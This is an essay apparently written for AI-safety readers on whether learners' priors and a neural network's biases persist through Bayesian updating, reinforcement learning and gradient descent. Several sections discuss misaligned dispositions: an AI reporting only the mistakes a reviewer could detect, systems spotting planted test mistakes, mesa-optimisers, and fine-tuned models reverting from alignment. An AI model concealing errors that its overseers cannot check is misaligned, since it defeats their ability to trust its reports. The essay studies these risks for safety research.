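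Freedman showed in 1965 that when there are infinitely many outcomes, most priors, in the topological sense, converge on the truth for only a negligible set of truths, even though they give probability to every region of hypotheses. He returned to the subject with Persi Diaconis in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986). Some special priors do always converge. Belot reports a rule of thumb among statisticians that giving probability to every region is enough for convergence in models with finitely many parameters, but that models with infinitely many need a prior that spreads its probability more carefully.

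A neural network has a finite number of weights, so the theorems about infinite models don't apply to it directly. But the machine example fails within a hundred numbers, and a finite list of copies could produce the same result for any practical length of training.

### Two learners who never agree

In a preliminary draft titled *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, Miller and Sanchirico (1997) found that two learners with randomly chosen priors have zero probability of coming to agree about the next bit in an endless sequence. Almost surely, each learner is certain that the sequence belongs to some set that the other considers impossible.

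The proof uses the fact that a prior over sequences is equivalent to a list of forecasts, one for each possible history, so one can choose a prior at random by drawing each forecast separately. In one example, each forecast is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Even if the true chances are also always 1/3 or 2/3, the learner has a 50% chance of being wrong at each step, so its forecast is off by 1/3 infinitely often. Past data doesn't help, because the prior's forecast after one history is unrelated to its forecast after any other.

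Real learners don't have priors like that, and Miller and Sanchirico didn't claim that they do. They were criticizing economists who treated the conditions for agreement as technicalities that rule out a few perverse cases. Agreement depends mostly on those conditions. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that absolute continuity, the condition in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient. Miller and Sanchirico concluded that a theory of learning needs substantive assumptions about beliefs, preferably based on how people behave.

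Such assumptions needn't be very detailed. Zaffora Blando proved that two learners with computable priors will merge if they agree about which data sequences are random, in the technical sense that no algorithm could detect a pattern in them. Random sequences still obey statistical laws, such as having a stable long-run share of heads, so the learners are in effect agreeing on what regularities to expect. Two networks of the same design share much more structure than two priors drawn at random, so the 1997 result gives little reason to expect them to disagree about data like their training data.

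Disagreement can also persist because the evidence is uncertain. Someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight may become 70% confident that it is green without becoming certain of anything. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extended the Blackwell–Dubins result to some kinds of uncertain evidence, but found that with other kinds, rational learners with the same information can keep disagreeing.

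### Hypotheses that no data separate

For the coin tossed only by day, the answer would always depend on the prior because two hypotheses fitted all the data equally well. Statisticians call this nonidentifiability. In Belot's example, a learner who hears only the results of the tosses can learn a coin's bias, but never whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The KL divergence between such hypotheses is zero, so no number of observations can overturn a prior that favors one of them.

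Suppose an AI system learns from examples what to do about mistakes in its own work. It could learn the honest rule, which is to report every mistake, or a lookalike rule, which is to report only the mistakes a reviewer could find. The system starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the honest rule, and one example in a hundred has the wrong label. It then sees a million examples, all with mistakes that a reviewer could find.

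| Evidence so far | Odds on the honest rule | Probability of the honest rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| A million mistakes that a reviewer could find | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The same million, then one undetectable mistake labelled "report" | 891 to 1 | 99.9% |
| The same million, then one undetectable mistake labelled "conceal" | 1 to 11 | 8% |

The million examples leave the odds at 9 to 1 because each label is equally probable under both rules. A single example of the untested kind has a likelihood ratio of 99 in one direction or the other, so it shifts the odds more than all the others together. The kinds of examples in the data matter much more here than the number of examples. If one example in a million were of the untested kind on average, a million examples would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

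This is probably the most important case for safety, because training data often fits a safe motive and one that merely looks safe equally well. The problem arises partly because someone has to evaluate an answer to label it good or bad, so training examples tend to come from situations in which someone can check. In those situations, a motive that produces good behavior only under inspection leads to the same answers as an honest one, so more training of the same kind won't help, however long it lasts.

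Developers can try to create the missing examples by planting a mistake that the system has reason to think nobody could find, then rewarding the system for reporting it. This works only if the system can't tell that the mistake was planted. If it can, the example is another mistake that a reviewer could find, and both rules fit it equally well. More capable systems may be better at noticing planted mistakes, which could leave developers with fewer examples that distinguish the two rules.

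However, a soft preference for safety could also do the most good when the evidence doesn't separate two hypotheses, because the prior odds then carry over in full. If the evidence does separate them, a more extreme prior takes only slightly more data to override. Raising the odds on the honest rule from 9 to 1 to 900 to 1 before training reduces the chance of the lookalike from 10% to about 0.1%, and no amount of data on which the two agree will undo that reduction. A prior that favoured the lookalike would persist in the same way.

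The calculation applies to an ideal learner, which assigns a probability to each rule. For an ordinary neural network, odds of 9 to 1 could at best mean that nine in ten training runs end with one rule and the rest with the other. A developer who trains and releases one system would then have a one-in-ten chance of releasing one that learned the wrong rule, with no sign of it in the training results.

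### Must a Bayesian expect to succeed?

Belot argues that the convergence theorems, which Bayesians usually welcome, make their account of rationality immodest. He objects to a requirement that Stewart and Nielsen state in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*: a coherent agent must give probability 1 to converging on the truth about any event whose truth the observations determine. He argues that there are problems of this kind on which every prior fails, yet the agent must still be certain of success.

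One of his examples concerns Saturn's moon Hyperion, whose motion may be chaotic. Suppose a sequence of bits records, second by second, which of two points on Hyperion's surface is closer to the centre of Saturn, and a learner has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Any finite string of bits is compatible with either answer. If the learner is open-minded, meaning that no finite string settles the question for it permanently, then some sequence will keep it changing its mind for ever. Such a sequence repeats a pattern until the learner thinks the sequence is probably periodic, departs from the pattern until the learner thinks it probably isn't, then repeats a longer pattern, and so on. If the learner isn't open-minded, some finite string will settle it permanently on one answer, and some continuation of that string makes that answer wrong.

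Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many sequences, and open-minded priors fail on typical ones. Any method of guessing has the same difficulty, but Bayesians must assign a total probability of zero to the sequences on which their own method fails. Belot makes a similar point about weather forecasts. If it snows on exactly those days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, the forecasts are badly miscalibrated, yet a Bayesian forecaster must be certain that nothing like this will happen.

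This may be less worrying than it sounds, because "typical" is a topological term here and doesn't mean "probable". Belot himself explains that a set can be negligible in his sense and still contain every point of an interval except a set of total length zero. A sequence that reverses once the learner has settled on a prediction is also more to be expected from an opponent than from a natural source such as a moon. These points don't fully answer Belot, though, because he claims only that a reasonable person should be allowed to give failure some probability, not that failure is likely.

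*Deceptive Credences* (2020) summarises Adam Elga's reply that Bayesians can be modest if they give up countable additivity, the assumption that the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without it, each whole number can have probability zero of being chosen, even though one of them is certain to be chosen.

This allows a learner to be modest, because it can give weight to hypotheses that no data can separate. Suppose a coin is either fair forever or fair only up to some toss N, chosen in the way just described, after which it always lands tails. Since N is certain to come later than any given toss, every finite run of tosses has the same probability under both hypotheses. A learner who starts at 50:50 between them is still at 50:50 after a million tails in a row, and knows in advance that it will never find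 out which is true. Pomatto and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which two opinions agree on every finite history and the data therefore support them equally.

That is a drawback, since most people would want a million tails to change their minds. *Deceptive Credences* raises a more serious worry. It gives conditions under which an agent's credences approach certainty in a false hypothesis, and the agent can't distinguish this from becoming certain of a true one.

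Simon Huttegger has answered Belot in two papers. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he accepts that ordinary probability theory can't properly express the idea that some hypotheses can never be reached by finite evidence. He proposes a framework based on nonstandard mathematics, which allows infinitely small quantities. In this framework, convergence can fail with a positive probability that is not infinitely small. According to *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025), Belot's critics have mostly attacked his other assumptions rather than his demand for open-mindedness.

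Huttegger had earlier given a less radical reply in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015). He argued that most of the concern disappears if we think of convergence as learning from a very large but finite number of observations. A Bayesian is certain that it will converge to the truth in the infinite limit, but it can admit in advance that it may still be wrong after any fixed number of observations. For example, a learner that starts out treating all possible heads rates for a coin as equally likely assigns a probability of about one in five to its estimate being off by more than five percentage points after 100 tosses.

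## What if the learner's own choices decide what it learns from?

The learners discussed so far did not choose their data. An agent's actions partly determine what data it gets, so even a weak prior can last forever if the agent never gathers the evidence that would correct it.

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. It knows that the first pays $1 half the time. The second pays $1 70% of the time, but the learner starts with a Beta(1,3) prior, as if it had seen one success and three failures, so it estimates the rate at 0.25. If it always takes the option that looks better, it will never try the second, so its estimate will stay at 0.25 and it will earn an average of 20 cents a round less than it could. A bystander with the same prior who watched the second option being played would typically reach an estimate of 0.5 after about five rounds. Cromwell's rule doesn't help,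 since the prior already gives every rate between 0 and 1 some probability.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A learner that cares about future rounds has a reason to experiment, but that only partly solves the problem. If the learner values each round's reward at 90% of the previous round's, its best plan is never to try the second option. At 99%, its best plan is to try it, but the first try fails 30% of the time. A failure lowers the learner's estimate for that option to 0.20, and it then does best to return to the first option for good. Later runs of bad luck raise the total chance of abandoning the better option to roughly 35%.

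*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) established the general point for a seller who has to find out which price earns most. Customers' decisions give information only about the price they were offered. Even a seller who follows the best possible long-run plan has a positive probability of settling on the wrong price and never testing the right one again, which economists call incomplete learning. It is rational for the seller to stop experimenting once another test no longer seems worth the money it would cost.

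### Dogmatic priors

An agent can also avoid an option because it expects disaster. Leike and Hutter studied this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), using AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives some prior probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but it shows what ideal reasoning can and can't achieve.

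Take any computable policy π, meaning a rule that fixes what to do after every possible history. Now imagine an environment ν that behaves normally while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. They combine ν with ξ, an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, to make what they call a dogmatic prior:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

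Here ε is a small number that the designer chooses. After rescaling, ν has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has the rest. While the agent follows π, both give exactly the same predictions, so these weights never change. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, on a scale where the maximum reward is 1. Therefore

value of departing from π ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

As long as the agent expects a reward above ε from continuing with π, continuing is its only optimal action. If ε is 0.01, the agent gives hell a probability of 99% and keeps to π unless it expects less than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so.

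As with the coin tossed only by day, the agent is missing some of the evidence, but here its own choices keep it from seeing that evidence. The agent may still look well informed, since Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's predictions about its own policy converge on the truth and only its beliefs about actions it doesn't take can stay wrong. If the policy π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will do the same and score worse than random guessing.

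The construction doesn't depend on a single strange environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof by giving each environment a twin with hell attached and weighting the twin much more heavily. But Leike and Hutter point out that in certain environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent with a long enough horizon converges on the best policy, whatever its prior.

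A dogmatic prior is attractive to a designer who wants a safety bias to last. Suppose π is a cautious policy, such as asking a person before every irreversible step. Unlike the robot's deference in the off-switch game, a dogmatic agent's caution wouldn't fade, because nothing it sees while being cautious is evidence about what would happen if it stopped. The designer doesn't need a hard limit, or even a very extreme prior, to make the caution last.

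However, the reward condition is a serious weakness. If the agent can't complete a task by permitted means, caution earns it almost nothing, so it loses little by abandoning caution. The prior can also collapse after one accidental departure from π, no matter how long the agent has followed π before. Under ν, any reward after a departure is impossible, so if the agent departs by accident and then earns something, the probability of ν falls to zero. A milder threat could survive a few accidents, but the evidence against it would accumulate with each one, as in the coin examples.

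The same method also protects any computable policy, including a harmful one, so the designer has to get π right at the start. The usual remedy for a bad prior is to force the agent to explore. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, which explores enough to escape its prior in the long run, but they warn that it must take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration can remove useful fears as well as mistaken ones, and the agent may do real damage if a fear was justified.

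### Can RL reward what a model never does?

A language model trained with RL faces a similar problem, because it gets rewards only for text it produces. One common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem, scores them, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If every answer fails, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from that group.

In theory, this needn't matter. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it was before RL. The ideal solution to the penalised problem has the same form as Bayes' rule:

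probability after RL ∝ probability before RL × e^(β × reward)

The base model acts as the prior, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With β at 20 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a correct answer that the base model gives one time in a million would end up favoured by almost 500 to 1. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every possible next piece of text a positive probability, so no finite answer is ruled out before or after training.

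But the algorithm has to find the answer by sampling. In a thousand attempts, a one-in-a-million answer has only a 0.1% chance of appearing.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this effect in small language models, controlling the models' prior by training them from scratch on nine million simple puzzle games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is 57%, so it is better to switch. The base models chose the hammer 56% of the time then, and RL raised this to 77%. After one failure, when switching is premature, RL lowered the figure from 22% to 10%. So when the models already tried both tools often enough, RL moved them towards the better choice in each case.

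The researchers then made early switching rare in the training games. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 RL runs learned it, and RL cut the small probability that the base models had given it by a quarter to a half. Whether a run learned to switch depended on the expected number of groups containing at least one winning switch, which the researchers could calculate in advance. A run with about 35 such groups expected had an even chance of learning. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which none had learned with the original amount.

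This makes rarity a much bigger obstacle than it is for a passive Bayesian learner, which needs only 2.3 more nats of evidence when the truth starts out ten times less probable. In the puzzle world, making the switch ten times rarer raised the predicted budget for an even chance from about 4 times the original to about 40 times. The number 35 is specific to these small models and this puzzle, but the roughly tenfold increase has a more general cause. If an action is ten times rarer, a model has to make about ten times as many attempts to see it succeed as often.

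However, the model could learn the action without it succeeding on every rule. Runs usually learned to switch tools on all nine tested rules or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule during RL, but its probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit from the other rules.

### How far does the base model's support reach?

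Researchers have argued about the same limit in larger models, mostly using mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

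With enough attempts, a model might get the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 29 problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

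The main challenge came from ProRL, a method for prolonged RL that Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It adds measures to keep the model exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference model that the penalty uses. Liu's team claimed that ProRL expands what a model can solve, particularly on puzzles where the base model does badly. Wu and colleagues, whose co-authors include Liu, then compared ProRL models with their base model question by question, with thousands of attempts per question on many of the tests. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. But it failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

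These totals don't show RL's large gains in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, RL raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, although the base and RL-trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts the base model scored higher, at 40% compared with 30%.

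Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced the clearest example of RL going further. They invented a programming language based on an old factory-building game, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of problems, a four-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, and RL with a pass/fail reward didn't help. They then rewarded programs for each test case passed, and switched to the pass/fail reward after this warm-up. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

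This counts against the claim that a base model's observed successes set a fixed boundary. It is still consistent with the rule that RL reinforces only what a model produces, since the model produced programs that passed some tests, and rewarding those led it to full solutions. The 12,800 failures show only that the average success rate was probably below one in 4,000, not that the starting probability was zero.

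Other experiments suggest that the result depends on how close a task is to what the model already knows. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found true gains only on tasks slightly beyond what pretraining had covered, where pass@128 improved by up to 42%. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), RL expanded what models could solve on logic puzzles that were probably rare in pretraining. On competition mathematics, the base model caught up with the 7-billion-parameter RL model as attempts increased, but not with the 32-billion one. Learning through RL therefore seems to become harder, rather than impossible, as tasks get further from the base model's support, and developers can reduce the difficulty with partial rewards, easier practice problems or more computing power.

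A safety bias could persist through RL if early training makes a dangerous strategy so rare that the model never tries it. RL can't reinforce a strategy that never appears, even if it would have earned a higher reward. But this protection could fail if the model trains long enough to find the strategy by chance, if intermediate steps toward it earn partial rewards, or if a habit the model learns elsewhere carries over.

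### Training on the previous learner's output

A learner's choices can also shape the data for its successors. In iterated learning, each learner receives data from the one before, adopts a hypothesis and produces data for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) uses this process to model how languages pass from one generation to the next. Their earlier paper, *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, showed that a chain of rational Bayesian learners converges to their shared prior.

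This holds when each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose that the hypotheses in some generation already follow the prior P(h). The data they produce then have the probabilities P(d) that a learner would expect before seeing anything. Averaging the next generation's posteriors over those data gives

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

so the prior reproduces itself. Under mild conditions, chains with other starting points move towards it. How much data each learner passes on affects the speed of this process but not where it ends.

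In 2007, Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths showed that the outcome can differ if each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling from its posterior. Consider two languages, A and B, and a prior that favours A by 60% to 40%. Each learner hears two utterances from the previous one, and speakers produce a form typical of their own language 75% of the time. If learners sample, 60% of generations in a long chain will speak A. If they choose the more probable language, they adopt B only after hearing two B-like utterances, and 87.5% of generations speak A. A prior of 51% would have the same effect, because the prior changes the choice only when a learner hears one utterance typical of each language. With three utterances there are no such ties, and the two languages become equally common.

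Outside data limits how far a chain of learners drifts back to its prior when each one learns from tosses simulated by the last. Learner A from the first coin example estimated a rate of about 0.65 after 1,000 real tosses. It then picks a rate from its posterior and simulates 1,000 tosses for a successor with the same prior, which does the same for the next learner. After ten successors, the average estimate has fallen to about 0.38, and after fifty it is back to 0.20, where the prior began. If 100 of every learner's 1,000 tosses are real, the average settles at 0.45, the same estimate those 100 tosses would give alone. The simulated tosses slow down the change but add no information about the coin. If every learner keeps the original 1,000 real tosses in addition to its simulated ones, the average stays at 0.65.

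Experiments with language models broadly agree with this. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that when each model was trained on text from the previous one, later models lost the rarer parts of the original distribution. Part of the loss comes from sampling, since a rare phrase that one model doesn't produce is missing from the next model's data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported the same year that this collapse didn't occur when they added the generated text to the original data instead of replacing the original data with it.

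RL also trains a model on its own output, using a reward to select which outputs to keep. Using the same base model and dataset, Wu and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate solutions supplied from outside. With 256 attempts at each question, fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six mathematics benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

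A developer who trains each model mostly on its predecessor's output might therefore preserve a built-in preference for safety, or even strengthen it, as happened to language A. A slight preference for flattery could grow in the same way. Fresh data from people would weaken both preferences, unless those people rewarded one of them.

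## Does training a neural network wash out its starting biases?

Developers usually train ordinary neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error on them. This process doesn't apply Bayes' rule, so the theorems about priors apply to networks only to the extent that SGD reaches the same result as a Bayesian learner would.

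### The prior in an untrained network

Even before training, a neural network is more likely to compute some functions than others. Training usually starts from random weights, and each random draw of weights gives the network a particular function, which assigns an output to every input. The share of draws that produce a given function is that function's probability under the network's implicit prior. This prior depends on the architecture and the spread of the random weights, not on the training data.

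Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this starting bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a problem small enough to analyse fully. Their functions take seven bits and return one, so there are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. If all functions had been equally likely, practically none would have turned up twice.

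The effect of this preference for simple functions depends on how many complex functions there are. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2 to the power of K, so a function picked at random is almost certain to be complex. In the standard version of the network, the probability of each function falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. The researchers then drew the starting weights from a bell curve eight times as wide, which weakens the bias. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one (a difference of 58 nats), but complex functions were so numerous that the network usually produced one of them.

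The researchers next trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit 64 examples perfectly and differ only on the rest. In Bayesian terms, each of these has a likelihood of 1 and all others have a likelihood of 0, so the data eliminate the others but leave the relative odds among the remaining functions as the prior set them. When the target function was simple, the standard network predicted the unseen inputs much better than the one with the wider starting weights, and a learner that picked at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance. On very complex targets, all three did badly. Both networks had the same architecture and fitted their training data perfectly, so a bias that came only from the scale of the starting weights had survived training.

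To test whether Bayes' rule predicts the outcome in detail, Mingard and colleagues approximated the average posterior after m examples as

P(f | m examples) ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is the share of all inputs on which the function f is wrong. By this formula, a function that is wrong on a quarter of the inputs has about a one in 100 million chance of fitting 64 examples, while one that is wrong on a single input out of 128 has a 60% chance. Data are very good at removing bad hypotheses and poor at removing nearly correct ones. The researchers grouped functions by complexity, and compared the predictions with a thousand SGD runs for each case. The formula captured the main trends for three target functions, several amounts of data and both versions of the network. As m grew, the trained networks ended up closer and closer to the target's complexity.

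The prior washes out here only as the examples cover more of the 128 inputs. No training set could cover more than a tiny part of all possible photographs or conversations.

In the same experiments, the researchers also imposed a hard limit by discarding every function above a complexity ceiling, which they varied. When the ceiling was below the target's complexity, the learners typically couldn't fit even the training data. They made the fewest errors on new inputs when the ceiling matched the target's complexity. Raising it further steadily increased the errors of the learner with no bias, but made little difference to the standard network, because its soft bias towards simplicity already kept it away from the functions that the ceiling would have removed.

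It is uncertain how far this extends to large models. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in networks trained on two standard sets of small images, but those networks were too big for them to calculate the likelihoods. They also expect SGD to add other biases, and think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from these rather than from the simplicity bias of random weights.

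### Do bigger models rely on their biases more?

Evan Hubinger (2019), posting as evhub, argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that inductive biases still matter as datasets and models grow. People sometimes argue the opposite, because a prior becomes negligible with enough data, but he called this a mistake. His argument depends on double descent, a phenomenon he had described two weeks earlier in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*.

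As networks trained on the same data get larger, their errors on new cases first fall, then rise as the networks begin to fit noise. This is the classical picture of overfitting. The errors peak at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit every training example. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that errors fall again beyond this threshold. Their explanation is that hardly any setting of the weights fits the data at the threshold, whereas a much larger network has many that do, so training can reach one that the inductive bias favours. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same pattern in several kinds of network, including transformers, the architecture behind language models. In one setting, four and a half times as much data made performance worse, because a model that had been well past the threshold was now near it.

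Hubinger concluded that all the improvement past the threshold comes from the implicit prior. If that prior favours simplicity, larger models that fit their data perfectly are in a sense simpler than smaller ones that do so. This matters for safety because he and others worry about mesa-optimisers, trained models that have learned to search for ways to achieve some goal, possibly not the intended one. A general search procedure can produce complicated behaviour very compactly, so a strong preference for simplicity might favour it.

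Rohin Shah objected in the comments that double descent is real but may not occur in most realistic settings, so he wouldn't accept a conclusion as strange as "larger models are simpler" because of it. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit their training data perfectly, so what happens past the point where models can do so wouldn't matter. He added that the original claim had conflated two effects. More data reduces the influence of inductive bias when model size is fixed, while a bigger model increases it when the data is fixed, since the same data has to narrow down more candidates.

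Hubinger narrowed his claim in reply to another commenter. He was certain only that, among models that fit the same data perfectly, the larger ones are simpler, though he thought larger models also tend to be better at finding simple solutions in general. He and Shah discussed whether an ideal Bayesian learner would show double descent too. Shah pointed out that this would normally require the smaller models to lack the best hypothesis, and Hubinger agreed that he had this in mind. Shah added that a Bayesian learner uses its prior from the start, not only after it has fitted the data. Hubinger accepted this but thought current training methods might give the prior less weight than Bayes' rule would.

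Another commenter, samsamoa, said that double descent disappears if developers stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, which he said they do in all realistic settings. Hubinger replied that this made sense, but that the broader lesson was that bigger models are better because they have better inductive biases as well as more capacity. samsamoa objected only to the idea of a sharp change between regimes, and thought that both factors contribute smoothly at every model size.

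Shah's separation of data from size seems the most useful part of the exchange because it suggests that the answer depends on the stage of training. Pretraining uses too much text for a language model to fit perfectly, which puts it in the regime Shah describes. Fine-tuning may use only a few thousand examples on a model with billions of weights. Many settings of those weights fit the examples equally well, so biases from earlier training could decide how the model behaves on everything else.

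### A bias that grows with the data

In the coin examples, the prior entered the sum once and stayed the same size. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models like neural networks, and it describes a second kind of bias that grows as data accumulate. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI safety.

The theory treats a solution as a region of weight space rather than a single point, since many slightly different settings perform almost equally well. To compare two solutions, it adds up the posterior probability of each whole region. Minus the logarithm of that total (before rescaling) is called the free energy, and the solution with the lower free energy is the more probable. For n examples it is approximately

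free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's average loss per example, measured in nats, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The second term arises because, after n examples, only weight settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's best remain plausible. As n grows, these settings' share of the prior shrinks in proportion to n^−λ. A simple solution sits in a broad basin, where the weights can change a good deal without raising the loss much, so this share shrinks slowly. An ordinary prior that gives every setting of the weights some probability adds only a constant, which is among the smaller terms the formula omits.

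Suppose one solution is simple but slightly inaccurate, and a rival's loss is 0.001 nats per example lower but its λ is 50 higher. The rival gains 0.001n nats from its better fit and loses 50 log n from its greater complexity.

| Examples | Value of the better fit | Cost of the complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | Simple, by 451 nats |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Simple, by 476 nats |
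| 671,000 | 671 | 671 | About even |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | Complex, by 309 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 806 | Complex, by 9,194 nats |

The more accurate solution overtakes the simple one only after about 670,000 examples. Up to 50,000 examples, each additional one increases the simple solution's lead. An explicit prior affects the crossover far less than the difference in loss between the two solutions does. Making the prior favor the simple solution by an extra factor of a million would delay the crossover by only about 15,000 examples, whereas halving the difference in loss would delay it to about 1.4 million.

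If the two losses are equal, the simpler solution leads at every dataset size, and its lead grows from 345 nats after 1,000 examples to 691 after a million. In the earlier example, an honest rule and a lookalike agreed on every mistake a reviewer could find, and a million such examples left the odds at 9 to 1 because each rule counted as a single hypothesis. But in a network, each rule corresponds to a region of weights, so the odds can drift towards the simpler rule even though no example favours either. More training of the same kind therefore makes the network safer if the honest rule is simpler, and less safe if the lookalike is.

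Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suspect that the unsafe solution will often be the simpler one. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a heuristic that complies with the specification on most training inputs could need far fewer effective parameters than a faithful implementation. They add that developers who compress a model to run it on a phone or a robot trade accuracy for lower complexity, which could push the model further toward the unsafe solution. However, they don't measure the complexity of an honest or a dishonest solution in a real model. Honesty could also be simpler in some cases, since a model that conceals some mistakes has to work out which ones a reviewer could find.

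Most of the theory's results concern Bayesian posteriors, and SGD does not necessarily find the settings that the posterior favours. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liam Carroll and others in which SGD behaved similarly to the posterior. Small transformers learning a regression task first moved towards a general solution with a low estimated λ, then towards a solution that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated λ. More training steps had much the same effect as more examples have in the theory.

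### Order and age

The order of the evidence does not affect a Bayesian learner's final beliefs if the observations are independent given the hypothesis, but it can heavily affect what a neural network learns.

In 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams compared two ways of training image classifiers. One network trained on half the data and then continued training on all of it, which is called a warm start. The other started from random weights and trained on all the data. Both fit the training images equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on new images. A Bayesian learner would have reached the same beliefs either way.

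Some early training data also does lasting damage. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported in 2018 that networks trained for too long on blurred images never fully recovered after switching to sharp ones. They compared this to the critical periods of animal development, when an untreated cataract can permanently impair sight. Training on upside-down images early on caused no such lasting harm, so the kind of defect matters. Blurring removes the fine detail from which a network builds its basic visual features, while flipping an image preserves it.

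Networks can also become worse at learning in general. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, until they learn no better than a shallow network. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevented the decline.

Researchers established these effects mainly in image classifiers and simulated robots, so their size in large language models is uncertain. If they do carry over, an early bias could last longer than the number of examples would predict. But loss of plasticity protects bad dispositions as well as good ones, so it also makes a model harder to correct.

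### Do language models spring back?

Late training may have a less lasting effect on a model than early training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned language models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their theoretical argument uses the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. They consider a model that has to compress a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset meant to teach safe behaviour, and a few new examples that disturb the model. According to their theorem, the disturbance worsens the compression of each dataset at a rate inversely proportional to its size. With a trillion words of pretraining text and 10 million of alignment text, compression of the alignment text would worsen about 100,000 times as fast. They compare the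 datasets to springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring more.

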